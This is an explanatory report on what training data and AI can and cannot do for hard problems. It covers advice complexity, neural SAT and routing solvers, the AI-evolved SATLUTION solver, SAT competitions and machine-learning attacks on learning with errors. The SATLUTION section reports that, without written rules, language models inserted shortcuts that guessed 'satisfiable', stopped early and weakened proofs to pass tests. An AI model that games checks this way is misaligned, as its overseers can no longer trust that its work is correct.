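Training data can replace a hard computation, but it can't do everything that advice can. Pérez-Guijarro (2024), in *On classical advice, sampling advise and complexity assumptions for learning separations*, proved that BPP/samp, the class of problems solvable in randomized polynomial time with training data, is strictly smaller than P/poly, the class solvable in polynomial time with an advice string that depends only on the input's length.

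The proof uses problems in which exactly one input of each length n has the answer "yes". The advice only has to specify that input, which takes n bits. Random examples are nearly useless because almost all of them are labelled "no". With 100-bit inputs drawn uniformly, the chance that a million examples include the "yes" input is less than one in 10²⁴.

A sampler could favour some inputs over others, but the one input whose answer is "yes" might not be among them. Pérez-Guijarro turns this into a proof by listing every combination of a fast sampler, a fast learner and a polynomial number of examples. For each combination in turn, the proof picks a new input length and places the "yes" input where that combination fails. No combination on the list can solve the resulting problem, though n bits of advice are enough to solve it for inputs of length n.

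The result changes if the distribution of examples doesn't have to come from a fast program. Training data can then do everything advice can, because the distribution can encode the advice. To encode the bits 101, for example, we could draw the numbers 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. Each number is the position of a bit, and the position of a 1 is twice as likely to be drawn as the position of a 0, so the learner can recover the bits by counting. For q bits of advice, 1,200q³ examples are enough for a two-thirds chance of recovering every bit correctly.

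The learner never looks at the labels in this scheme, so the choice of examples in a dataset can convey information, as well as their labels. Pérez-Guijarro also showed that for any distribution of examples, some problem is not learnable from that distribution but is learnable from a different one.

### Why advice probably can't solve SAT

Every problem in BPP/samp is also in P/poly, so limits on advice apply to training data too. To see why, suppose we run a learner on 18n separate training sets and take a majority vote. For any one input, the vote is wrong with probability at most e⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs of length n, so the vote is wrong on at least one of them with probability at most (2/e)ⁿ, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for n = 100. Some choice of training sets and random bits must therefore make the vote right on every input, and that choice can serve as advice.

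The main limit on advice comes from a theorem by Richard Karp and Richard Lipton about the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that begins with NP. A problem in NP is to decide whether a solution exists. Problems on the second level involve two alternating moves, such as deciding whether every move by an opponent has a winning reply, and each higher level adds another move. Most theorists believe that each level contains problems that are not in the levels below. Karp and Lipton proved that if NP-complete problems were in P/poly, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level, so the higher levels would contain no additional problems.

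The proof assumes that a fast algorithm can solve SAT when given short advice. The algorithm can then also find solutions, by fixing one variable at a time and checking that the rest of the formula can still be satisfied. The question "does every move have a winning reply?" therefore has the same answer as "is there a piece of advice that finds a winning reply to every move?", because we can check each reply that the algorithm finds. This reverses the order of "every" and "there is", and repeating the reversal shortens any longer game to two moves.

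Advice can solve a version of the halting problem that has only one question per input length, but it probably can't solve SAT, which has exponentially many formulas of each length. A short advice string can't store all their answers separately, so it would have to capture some regularity that the answers share.

So unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no polynomial-size training set can let a fast learner solve every SAT formula, even if every label is correct. This is again a worst-case result, and it doesn't rule out a learner that is right on most formulas.

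It also doesn't conflict with the ground-state theorem, even though the task is as hard as an NP-complete problem when no data is available. Advice has to be the same for all inputs of a given size, but the ground-state measurements come from the system whose properties we want to predict, so they can include answers specific to that system.

Data can also contain a rule that takes too long to extract. With unlimited computation, the number of examples needed to learn a rule would depend mainly on the VC dimension of the set of candidate rules, which is the size of the largest group of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) shows that, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, there is a class of rules that no polynomial-time learner can learn from any number of examples that depends only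 on the VC dimension. The result leaves open whether a fast learner could succeed if the number of examples also grew with the size of the inputs.

### Where the labels come from

What training data can add depends on how its labels are obtained. Molteni, Marshall and Dunjko (2025) point out in *Quantum Machine Learning Advantages Beyond Hardness of Evaluation* that if an ordinary computer could generate the labelled data efficiently, the data can't be what makes a hard problem easy.

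For example, anyone can produce millions of solved factoring problems by multiplying pairs of primes. If a fast learning algorithm could factor new numbers after training on these problems, a program could generate the problems itself, train the algorithm and factor new numbers quickly without any outside data.

The theorem of Yehuda and colleagues implies that fast generators for NP-hard problems probably also leave out some instances. For example, someone who wants labelled SAT formulas can make satisfiable ones by choosing an assignment first and keeping only clauses that it makes true. They can make unsatisfiable ones by hiding a small contradiction, such as the five-clause formula in the first section, among many other clauses. Every unsatisfiable formula made this way has a short proof, which is the hidden contradiction. A network could score well by learning to spot such contradictions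 and still fail on formulas without them.

A slow exact solver avoids this problem, but if each label takes an hour, 100,000 labels take about 11 years of processor time. A network trained on those labels can reuse that work on every later instance. The solver will run out of time on some instances, and if the researchers drop these, the dataset leaves out many of the hardest cases.

Measurements from quantum experiments can supply labels that no ordinary computer could produce efficiently. The theorem of Yehuda and colleagues doesn't cover these labels, because a quantum experiment has no random bits that someone could rerun. Molteni and colleagues studied functions that a quantum computer can evaluate efficiently but an ordinary computer can't. They proved that an ordinary computer also can't efficiently generate random inputs with correct labels for these functions, unless everything a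 quantum computer can do efficiently lies in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Their result doesn't imply that experiments can label NP-hard problems, which the later section on physical processes discusses.

Evolution is another source of data that is hard to produce. The protein-folding system AlphaFold learned from laboratory measurements of proteins, most of which evolution had selected because they worked in living cells. A random chain of amino acids hasn't been through that selection and may not fold into a stable shape, so AlphaFold's success on natural proteins is only weak evidence that it would succeed on arbitrary chains.

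## Neural and AI-written solvers for combinatorial problems

Researchers have tried three main ways of using AI on combinatorial problems such as SAT and the travelling salesman problem. Suppose a company wants a short delivery route through 1,000 addresses. A neural network can take the coordinates and output a route. A language model can read the list of addresses, reason about it in text and write a route. Or an AI system can write an ordinary route-finding program, which the company then runs.

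| | Network that outputs a solution | Language model that reasons in text | AI-written solver code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Solved examples, or a penalty for broken constraints | A large body of text, then rewards for correct answers | Test results of many candidate programs |
| Work for each new instance | Many passes through the network, usually on a graphics processor | Thousands of generated words or more | One run of an ordinary program |
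| Checking a proposed solution | Test it against the constraints | Test it against the constraints | Test it against the constraints |
| Checking a claim that no solution exists | Usually impossible, as the network gives no proof | Someone has to check the written argument | Another program checks the solver's proof |

Proving that a route is the shortest possible is much harder than checking that it is valid, and most methods in this section don't attempt a proof.

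### Networks that output a solution

A neural network for SAT is usually a graph neural network. It represents the formula as a graph that links each clause to the variables it contains, and it keeps a list of numbers for every clause and variable. In each round, the network updates each clause's numbers using those of its variables, then updates each variable's numbers using those of the clauses that contain it. After the last round, it converts each variable's numbers into "true" or "false".

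In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) compared graph neural networks with older methods on random formulas. They trained one network, NeuroSAT, in two ways. One version learned from solutions found by an ordinary SAT solver. The other learned without solutions, using only a penalty for clauses that its output left false. The second version did much better. One possible reason is that a formula often has many solutions, so training on a single one penalises the network for finding any of the others.

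The number of rounds also made a large difference. NeuroSAT did well with 512 rounds, or with twice as many rounds as variables, but poorly with 32. Skenderi and colleagues conclude that the number of rounds has to grow with the size of the formula, much as conventional methods need more steps for larger formulas.

The older methods in the comparison are simple. Focused Metropolis Search starts from a random assignment and repeatedly picks a false clause and one of its variables. It flips that variable if this reduces the number of false clauses. If the flip would increase the number by k, it still flips the variable with probability 0.37ᵏ on 3-SAT, so a flip that adds two false clauses has about a 14% chance of being accepted. These harmful flips help the search escape from assignments that no single flip can improve. Simulated annealing is similar, but it considers variables from the whole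 formula and accepts fewer harmful flips as it runs.

The table shows results for 3-SAT and for 4-SAT, which has four variables in each clause. The scores are for formulas with up to 256 variables, the largest size used in training. The "highest ratio" is an estimate of the most clauses per variable a method can handle in very large formulas. Random formulas stop having solutions at a ratio of about 4.27 for 3-SAT and 9.93 for 4-SAT.

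| Method | Solvable 3-SAT formulas solved | Solvable 4-SAT formulas solved | Highest ratio, 3-SAT | Highest ratio, 4-SAT | Seconds per 3-SAT formula with 1,024 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT (network) | 84.48% | 47.52% | 3.8 | 8.1 or less | 14.57 |
| QuerySAT (network) | 92.38% | 66.57% | 4.1 | 9.1 | 134.43 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.75% | 82.61% | 4.1 | 9.5 | 1.82 |
| Focused Metropolis Search | 99.98% | 95.15% | 4.2 | 9.8 | 1.83 |

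On 3-SAT, the better network comes close to the older methods and handles the same ratio as simulated annealing, though it takes over 70 times as long. On 4-SAT, it falls well behind. The scores may slightly favour Focused Metropolis Search, because a formula counted as solvable only if some method had solved it, and very long runs of Focused Metropolis Search had solved most of the formulas that counted. But that bias can't explain why simulated annealing also beats both networks.

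Graph colouring gave a similar result. The task is to colour the nodes of a network with a fixed number of colours so that no two linked nodes match. rPI-GNN solved 92.49% of the solvable cases with three colours, but only 68.68% with five. It trains a new network for every graph instead of learning from earlier cases as NeuroSAT does, so it is really an unusual search method. It therefore loses the main advantage of a trained network, which is that most of the computation is done before a new case arrives.

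Skenderi and colleagues point out that earlier papers mostly tested networks on 3-SAT and three-colouring. Conventional methods can solve random 3-SAT formulas until very close to the clause-to-variable ratio where solutions disappear, whereas no known method gets as close for 4-SAT. Nearly matching conventional methods on 3-SAT is therefore weak evidence that networks would do as well on harder problems. The networks also did worse on formulas with 1,024 variables, four times the largest training size, while the conventional methods remained stable.

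### Why some networks behave like a greedy rule

Neural solvers can also do worse than conventional ones on exactly the kind of instances they were trained on. Wu, Zhao and Arora (2026), in *Unrealized Expectations*, tested AI methods on the maximum independent set problem, which is to find the largest group of nodes in a network with no links between them. On random networks from the training distribution, the leading AI methods consistently did worse than KaMIS, a conventional solver running on a single processor. Some of them often failed to beat a simple greedy rule that repeatedly picks the node with the fewest links, then removes that node and every node linked to it.

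A small example shows how this rule goes wrong. Ann conflicts with Bob, Cat and Dan. Each of those three also conflicts with Eve, Fay and Gil, who all conflict with one another. Ann has three conflicts, Bob, Cat and Dan have four each, and Eve, Fay and Gil have five each. Following the rule means inviting Ann, who has the fewest conflicts, and crossing off Bob, Cat and Dan. Only one of the other three can then come, so the party has two guests, when inviting Bob, Cat and Dan would have made three.

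Wu and colleagues developed a way to list a network's choices in order and compare them with the greedy rule's. They found that AI methods that never undo a choice make choices much as the greedy rule does. A conventional solver can go back and change an earlier choice, such as the one about Ann. Adding a local search, which makes small changes to improve the network's answer, gave better results, but they were still not as good as those from KaMIS.

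These comparisons used random instances, which may be an unfair test. Random formulas and networks have few regularities to learn, and specialists have studied them for decades. Training might help more on real problems, where instances share structure that nobody has described.

### Tests on realistic instances

*FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of instances of eight problems, including routing, scheduling and choosing where to put warehouses, taken from competitions and public libraries. Each problem has an easy set, which the best conventional solvers now handle well, and a hard set of open or very demanding cases. Feng and colleagues tested 16 AI methods against the best conventional solver for each problem. Every solver had one hour per instance and one processor core, and the neural networks also had a graphics processor.

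Each answer's gap was the difference between its cost and the best known cost, divided by the larger of the two. A route twice as long as the best known had a gap of 50%, and a missing or invalid answer counted as 100%.

LEHD, a network that builds a route by choosing one city after another, had a reported gap of 0.72% on a standard set of artificial maps. On the easy travelling salesman maps, which have 1,002 to 18,512 cities, its gap rose to 10%, compared with 0.03% for LKH-3, the conventional solver. On the hard maps, which have up to 10 million cities, LEHD's gap was 77%. That figure partly reflects missing answers, because the network would have to run 10 million times to produce one route on the largest map and didn't finish within the hour.

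Most earlier studies trained and tested networks on artificial maps of one fixed size. FrontierCO's networks also learned from artificial instances, but they were tested on maps that vary in size and layout, and their training transferred poorly. It remains unclear how well a network would do after training on thousands of a company's own past deliveries, since the new cases would be more like the old ones.

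A network also needs more memory for larger instances, because it stores many numbers for each city or variable. Some networks ran out of memory on four of the eight problems.

Feng and colleagues also checked whether the networks contribute anything. They removed the trained part from two methods and measured what was left:

| Problem (easy set) | Simple method alone | With the network | Best conventional solver |
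|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 20.09% (2-opt) | 4.19% (DIFUSCO) | 0.03% (LKH-3) |
| Warehouse location | 6.50% (SCIP) | 3.22% (GCNN) | 0.00% (Gurobi) |

The 2-opt method repeatedly removes two links from a route and reconnects the pieces the other way, keeping the change only if it shortens the route. DIFUSCO uses a neural network to propose promising links before 2-opt is applied. GCNN uses a neural network inside SCIP, a general-purpose solver that splits a problem into cases, to choose which variable to split on. A poor choice slows SCIP down but can't make its final proof wrong.

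Both networks greatly improve fairly weak methods, but the results are still worse than those of the best solvers. It is unclear whether a network would also improve a strong solver. Gurobi's perfect score calls for some caution because Feng and colleagues used longer Gurobi runs to update the reference answers for that problem.

Another experiment suggests that neural networks pick up mostly local patterns. The Steiner tree problem is to connect a set of points at the lowest cost, for example with cable, when the connections may pass through extra junctions. Feng and colleagues used solutions from an exact solver to train one neural network to predict the junctions for points on a flat map and another to predict them for graphs, where points have links but no map positions. The first network quickly became accurate, but the second made no progress. On a map, whether a junction is useful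 depends mostly on what is nearby, which suits a neural network that passes information between neighbours. In a graph, it can depend on distant parts of the instance.

### Language models that reason through an instance

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It needs no special training for a given problem, because the prompt can include the rules along with the instance. Its training can also include puzzles with checkable answers, but if a fast generator produces them, the training set has the blind spots described in the previous section.

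Reasoning in text is slow compared with running a program. A random 3-SAT formula with 100 variables near the critical ratio has about 426 clauses. If a language model writes ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to check each clause, testing one assignment takes over 4,000 tokens. At 100 tokens per second, it can test about 84 of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments in an hour. The model would do better to follow the consequences of its guesses, but at ten tokens per step it would get through only 36,000 steps in that hour, while a SAT solver can make far more than that in a second.

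Long arguments are also vulnerable to errors. If each step is correct with probability 99.9% and errors are independent, an argument of 1,000 steps has no errors about 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 steps less than 1%. These figures are only a rough guide, because a model can recheck its work. Errors matter less when the answer is an assignment, which is easy to check, than when it is "no solution", where one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument.

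If a SAT test only asks whether a solution exists, a model can score well without solving anything. In the test set of Skenderi and colleagues, at least 19,806 of the 21,000 random 4-SAT formulas had a solution, so always answering "yes" would have been right at least 94% of the time. A model could also guess most answers from the ratio of clauses to variables, except near the critical ratio. Skenderi and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring the model to produce a solution. They note that some earlier networks had declared graphs colourable with fewer colours than the graphs need.

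Scores also mean something different when the model can run software. Suppose a school asks a model to fit eleven classes into ten rooms at the same hour. The model could reason about the timetable itself, or it could translate the request into a formula and call a SAT solver. If it calls the solver, the result depends on the translation and the solver, and is little evidence of how well the model can search. Translation can also introduce errors that the solver's proof will not reveal. For example, if the model leaves out a rule about room sizes, the solver may return an answer that is correct for the formula but wrong for the school.

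Language models may be more useful for recognising structure than for searching. A person who sees that a formula is about fitting pigeons into holes can settle it at once by counting, while a standard solver can't. At a workshop in July 2026, J. Fichte and colleagues presented work on AI agents that try to recover the original problem from a plain list of clauses, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, a participating research group. If this works reliably, a system could recognise a pigeonhole problem and choose a method that can count.

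A fixed reasoning model whose number of reasoning steps grows at most polynomially with input size is a polynomial-time algorithm, possibly a randomized one. It therefore can't solve every SAT formula unless every NP problem has such an algorithm. The same limit applies to the networks above. A model that calls a conventional solver avoids this limit only because the solver may run for exponential time.

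### AI systems that write solver code

In the third approach, a language model revises the code for a solver, which then runs on the problem instances as an ordinary program. A typical system starts with a working program and prompts the model to change it. The system runs each new version on test problems, keeps the better ones and gives the model the results before the next round. AlphaEvolve, a system Google introduced in 2025, improved single files of up to a few hundred lines in this way.

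FrontierCO tested three earlier or simpler systems of this type. The systems wrote programs for all eight problems, with average gaps between 7% and 10% on the easy sets and between 19% and 31% on the hard ones. But a few programs beat the best conventional solver. Self-Refine's program did so on the easy independent-set instances. It shrinks the network with simplification rules, solves what remains exactly if it is small, and otherwise improves and combines a pool of good solutions. FunSearch's program beat the best conventional solver on the hard cases of routing several delivery vehicles.

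The same systems did badly on the travelling salesman problem, although it is closely related to vehicle routing. Feng and colleagues suggest that language models know many published methods and can combine them, but can't reliably judge which combination will work. Most of the programs used familiar techniques such as simulated annealing, and every idea in the programs could be traced to an existing method. The quality of the tests matters a great deal because programs are selected mostly by their test results.

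### How SATLUTION evolves a SAT solver

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, applied this approach to complete SAT solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code. Their system, SATLUTION, started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, an annual contest that ranks solvers on a common set of formulas. Each cycle went as follows:

1. A language model reads the code and the results so far, and plans a change.
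2. Another model edits the solver's files and fixes errors that stop it from compiling.
3. The new solver runs on 115 very easy formulas, to catch crashes and obvious mistakes.
4. It then runs on a larger set of formulas with known answers. A checking program tests every solution against the formula and verifies a proof for every "no solution".
5. If it passes, it runs on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, spread over 800 machines, which takes about an hour.
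6. The system compares the results with those of other solvers, updates its written rules about what to avoid, and starts again.

The process ran for 70 cycles, which would have taken about 56,000 machine-hours if every cycle had reached the full test. But this computation is done only once, and the finished solver runs on a single processor without a language model.

The checks were essential. In an early trial without the starting rules, the models wrote shortcuts that guessed a formula was satisfiable and stopped early, and some edits weakened the proofs. Seven of 20 cycles failed, and eight more made the solver much slower. The final rules forbade guessing and any code aimed at particular formulas. Even with these rules, the system discarded 11 versions that crashed on some formulas, four that gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, and nine that were much slower than before.

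The choice of feedback also affected how the solver improved. The competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, the average running time with each unsolved formula counted as twice the time limit, or 10,000 seconds when the limit is 5,000. Yu and colleagues hid this score from the models until after cycle 33 to discourage tricks that improved only the score. While the main feedback was the number of formulas solved, the solver improved mostly at proving that no solution exists. When they added PAR-2, it improved more at finding solutions quickly.

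The changes include symmetry breaking, more compact clause storage and better switching between search strategies. The models added over 10,000 lines of code, and Yu and colleagues could not separate the effects of individual changes. The result is still a clause-learning solver, so the limits on resolution proofs apply to its core. When it gets past those limits on pigeonhole formulas, it does so through symmetry breaking, which one of the five starting solvers already had.

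### Was the 2025 winner designed by people?

Yu and colleagues then ran their solvers on the 400 formulas of the 2025 competition, which they had not used in the 70 cycles. Their best three solved 347, 345 and 344. On the same machines, the official winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334, and the runner-up, Kissat-public, solved 331. In the abstract, they describe this as beating the "human-designed" winners.

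That description doesn't fit the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB. Its own team, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), describe how they improved it with language models in *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*. They used DeepSeek-R1 to analyse strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 to propose new ones and Claude 3.7 to write the code. The text comes from a copy on a Chinese programming blog, but its seven authors match those that Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) list in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, the organisers' official presentation. Yu and colleagues themselves call AE-Kissat-MAB "the evolved solver" later in their paper.

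Ding and colleagues changed much less code than SATLUTION did. They started with a version of Kissat, a leading open-source solver, that switches between rules for choosing the next variable. It tracks how well each rule is working and uses the better one more often. The language models mainly rewrote the function that chooses which rule to use.

So the comparison is between two solvers that language models improved, both starting from human-written code. The runner-up, from Armin Biere's team, which develops Kissat, may better represent human design. SATLUTION's best solver solved 16 more formulas than it did. The University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* reports that Biere received an award in 2026 for open-source solvers whose code has formed the basis of many competition winners.

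The AI-improved winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, was strong on satisfiable formulas. In the official results, it solved 173 of them, ten more than Kissat-public, and its PAR-2 score on them was about half of Kissat-public's. It wasn't among the top three on unsatisfiable formulas.

### What carries over from one year to the next

SATLUTION's changes also helped on the 2025 formulas, which it had not used for tuning, and this is good evidence that it did more than memorise the 2024 ones. The size of the benefit is less certain. AE-Kissat-MAB solved 327 formulas in the official competition, seven fewer than on the machines of Yu and colleagues, so SATLUTION's lead of 13 is only about twice the difference that the change of machines made for one solver. Yu and colleagues ran both on the same machines, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but SATLUTION did not take part in the competition and the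 independent organisers have not confirmed its numbers. If Yu and colleagues picked their best three solvers after seeing the 2025 results, some of the lead could also be luck.

The two years' formulas are also not fully independent. According to Codel and colleagues, only 184 of the 400 formulas in 2025 were new submissions. Another 116 were older submissions that earlier competitions hadn't used, and 100 came from the contest's anniversary track. The people who write solvers supply many of the new formulas, since SAT Competition's call for entries requires each team to submit 20. At least ten of those must take MiniSat, an old solver, more than a minute to solve, but the team's own solver must be able to solve them within an hour.

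This rule makes the contest informative, because formulas that all solvers or none can solve don't separate the entrants. It also favours formulas that current methods can only just solve. A solver can therefore do well year after year without doing well on a new application, or on formulas too hard for anyone to have submitted. People have also tuned solvers to these contests for more than two decades, so SATLUTION's starting code was already adapted to such collections.

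In 2026 the SAT Competition introduced separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers. Under the rules in its *Competition Tracks*, these solvers are run on the same tests but can't win the regular prizes, so the regular winner's result doesn't show how well the best AI-written solver performed.

That winner ran on a single processor and combined Kissat with Satsuma, a symmetry-breaking tool. SAtRes reports that it solved 276 formulas. This number can't be compared with the previous year's 327 because the formulas were different, but the result does suggest that long-known methods such as symmetry breaking could still improve solvers.

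SAtRes also gives results for Mallob, its own solver that runs on many processors, which used Satsuma too. The table compares the total computing time each entry could use per formula.

| Entry | Processor cores | Time limit | Total core-seconds | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satsuma with Kissat | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 5,000 | 276 |
| Mallob | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 32,000 | 300 |
| Mallob | 800 | 200 seconds | 160,000 | 301 |

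The largest entry used 32 times as much computing time as the single-processor winner and solved 25 more formulas, an increase of about 9%. The systems differ in other ways, and splitting a search between processors wastes some effort. Even so, SATLUTION's 2025 lead of 13 formulas on one processor is substantial by this standard, and better code can substitute for a large amount of hardware.

### Solvers written for one kind of formula

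A competition solver must handle many kinds of formula, but a chip company may only need to solve formulas from its own design tools. The company might want a specialized solver, since a setting such as how often to restart can suit one kind of formula and not another.

Language models can now write such adaptations. *Automatically discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes AutoModSAT, which takes a clause-learning solver and searches for heuristics that work well on each of several sets of formulas from different applications. The code of a leading solver is over 250,000 tokens long, and many language models can read only about 200,000 at once. AutoModSAT therefore first divides the solver into modules, so that a model can work on one at a time.

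*Extracting Problem Structure with LLMs for Optimized SAT Local Search* (2025) proposes giving the language model the program that turns the original problem into a formula. That program still has names for the pigeons and holes, whereas a general solver receives only numbered variables. The model can use this extra information to find better starting points for the search. This is a position paper, so it mainly argues for the approach rather than measuring how widely it works.

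A specialised solver may become slow when the company changes its tools or designs, but its results can stay reliable as long as a separate program checks every solution and proof. The company can also limit the delay by alternating between the specialised solver and a general one, giving each half of the processor's time. This takes at most about twice as long as running only the faster of the two, so the company keeps at least about half of any speed-up on familiar formulas and takes at most about twice the general solver's time on unfamiliar ones.

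## Cryptography and other problems with no known shortcut

Cryptographers need hard problems, whereas engineers who give a formula to a SAT solver hope that it is easy. Every time a program creates a new secret key, it must also create a problem that nobody else can solve.

Basing a cipher on an NP-hard problem doesn't guarantee that the cipher is hard to break. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption scheme based on the subset sum problem, which is to pick numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. The problem is NP-hard, but the intended receiver has to be able to solve it, so they started with a list in which each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined, such as 2, 3, 7, 15 and 31. Anyone can solve such a list by working down from the largest number. They then disguised the list by multiplying every number by a secret factor and keeping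 the remainder after division by another secret number. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast method for solving lists disguised in this way, which showed that the scheme used only easy instances of subset sum.

### One-way functions

Cryptography needs problem instances that are hard on average and a fast way to generate them together with their answers. A one-way function provides both. A function f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm can compute f(x) from x, but every polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomised one, has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces f(x) when x is chosen at random. A chance is negligible if, for every fixed c, it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ as the input length n grows.

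A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert, so anyone who picks a random x and computes f(x) has created a hard problem and already knows its answer. Multiplying two large random primes is a candidate one-way function, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product.

Average-case hardness alone would not be enough for cryptography. In *Heuristica*, the blogger adeng describes Pessiland, another of Impagliazzo's five worlds, where some problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. People there could find plenty of hard instances, but they couldn't generate them along with the answers.

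Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, because it is easy to check whether a proposed input gives a known output, and if P equalled NP, it would be easy to find such an input as well. As far as anyone knows, P could differ from NP even if one-way functions don't exist. Apart from a few schemes such as the one-time pad, which needs a secret key as long as the message, all encryption relies on unproven assumptions of this kind.

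### Learning with errors

A large enough quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, so standards bodies have been looking for problems that seem hard for quantum computers too. Many of the new cryptographic schemes use learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The task is to find a secret list of numbers from equations that are slightly wrong.

In this small example, all arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that we keep only the remainder after dividing by 17. The secret is s₁ = 4 and s₂ = 7, and its owner publishes three equations:

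5s₁ + 3s₂ ≈ 8

2s₁ + 9s₂ ≈ 3

7s₁ + 4s₂ ≈ 4

The exact values are 7, 3 and 5, so the errors are +1, 0 and −1. With the exact values, eliminating one unknown from the first two equations gives the secret (4, 7). With the published values, the same steps give (16, 10), because the error of 1 in the first equation changes both numbers.

Here we can try all 289 possible secrets. Only (4, 7) and (7, 14) come within 1 of all three published values, and a fourth equation would usually rule out the wrong one. But the number of possible secrets grows exponentially with their length.

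The equations can serve as a public key. To send one bit, Alice adds some of them together. For example, the first and third give 12s₁ + 7s₂ ≈ 12. If her bit is 1, she adds 8, which is about half of 17, to the right side. This makes 20, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 17, so she sends 12s₁ + 7s₂ ≈ 3. If her bit is 0, she adds nothing. The owner of the secret calculates 12 × 4 + 7 × 7 = 97, which leaves a remainder of 12. Alice's 3 differs from 12 by 9, about half of 17, so the bit is 1.

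Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM, a standard based on a variant of LWE, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). Its smallest version, ML-KEM-512, has a secret of 512 numbers between −3 and 3 and does its arithmetic modulo 3,329.

### What a worst-case to average-case reduction adds

In LWE with uniformly random secrets, no secret is harder to find than a typical one, because we can shift any secret by a random amount. For example, if we pick the random list t = (6, 15), we add 5 × 6 + 3 × 15 = 75 to the first published value, 8. This gives 83, which is 15 modulo 17, so 5s₁ + 3s₂ ≈ 15 is a valid noisy equation for the shifted secret (10, 5). Using the same t to adjust the other equations gives an LWE problem with a uniformly random secret. A method that finds typical secrets can solve this problem, and subtracting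 t from the answer gives the original secret.

In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved a much more powerful result of this kind. It concerns lattices, the regular grids mentioned earlier in connection with the Closest Vector Problem. A lattice consists of all the points we can reach by adding whole-number multiples of some starting vectors. Finding a short vector in a lattice seems to be hard when the starting vectors are long and nearly parallel. Ajtai's average-case problem is to take a random list of vectors modulo q and find a combination with small whole-number coefficients that adds up to zero. Suppose a solver can do this for typical lists. In a later, simplified form, the proof then goes as follows:

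1. Take any lattice, however awkward, and draw many short random "noise" vectors. If they are just long enough, the position of each one within its cell of the lattice is almost uniformly random.
2. Round each position to one of q steps in every direction. The results are random vectors modulo q, whichever lattice we started with.
3. Give these vectors to the solver, which returns a small combination that adds up to zero.
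4. Apply the same combination to the noise vectors and correct for the rounding. The result is a lattice vector, and it is short because the noise, the corrections and the coefficients are all small.

Repeating this with the new vectors produces vectors whose length is within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible. So a fast method for typical instances would also find such vectors in the hardest lattices. In 2005 Regev proved a similar theorem for LWE, though his reduction needs a quantum computer. Other researchers later removed the quantum step in some cases.

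This is much better evidence than Merkle and Hellman had, but the worst-case problem could turn out to be easy. Approximating the shortest length to within these factors isn't NP-hard unless NP = coNP, so even a proof that P differs from NP would not show that LWE is secure. The reductions are also too loose to determine key sizes, so designers choose them by estimating how much computation the best known attacks need.

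### Transformers against learning with errors

LWE resembles an ordinary machine-learning task, since each equation is a noisy example of the same hidden rule. *SALSA* (Wenger, Chen and Lauter, 2022) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict an equation's published value from its coefficients.

If the network predicts well enough, an attacker can then recover the secret one entry at a time by changing the inputs. Suppose each entry of the secret is 0 or 1, and the attacker adds q/2 to one coefficient. The correct value stays the same if the matching entry is 0 and moves by q/2 if it is 1, so the attacker can identify the entry by comparing the network's predictions before and after the change.

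The first version handled secrets of up to 128 entries with only three ones, which exhaustive search could also find. Later versions first apply lattice reduction, a conventional technique that combines equations so that many of their coefficients become small. In *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) trained the network on larger datasets and showed it the same examples several times. The table gives the largest number of ones in a 0/1 secret that each method recovered. Cool and Cruel is a statistical attack that uses lattice reduction but no neural network.

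| Entries in the secret | Modulus | Alfarano and colleagues | Earlier networks | Cool and Cruel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | about 2¹² | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| 256 | about 2²⁰ | 70 | 33 | – |
| 512 | about 2²⁸ | 12 | – | 12 |
| 512 | about 2⁴¹ | 75 | 63 | 60 |

These are real results. The last row is far beyond exhaustive search, since there are about 10⁹¹ ways to place 75 ones among 512 entries. But much of the work is conventional lattice reduction, which took about 42 million processor-hours for the datasets, while training one network took about five days on a single graphics processor. Cool and Cruel also comes close to the network in two rows and equals it in another.

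The attacks work best with a large modulus and few non-zero entries. *Salsa Fresca* (2024) explains that if the sums seldom exceed the modulus, the problem is close to linear regression, the standard way to fit a straight-line rule to noisy data. When the sums wrap around many times, the rule is hard for networks to learn.

ML-KEM-512 has a modulus of about 2¹², and about 350 of its 512 secret numbers are non-zero on average. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks at the parameters of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, but with artificially sparse secrets. The transformer attack and the Cool and Cruel attack recovered secrets with 9 to 11 non-zero numbers in 28 to 36 hours, while one standard lattice attack recovered none in over 1,100 hours. These attacks can therefore beat a conventional one on sparse secrets, but the secrets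 they recovered had far fewer non-zero numbers than ML-KEM's. They matter more for homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data and where designers sometimes consider sparse secrets to save time.

### Neural networks and reduced ciphers

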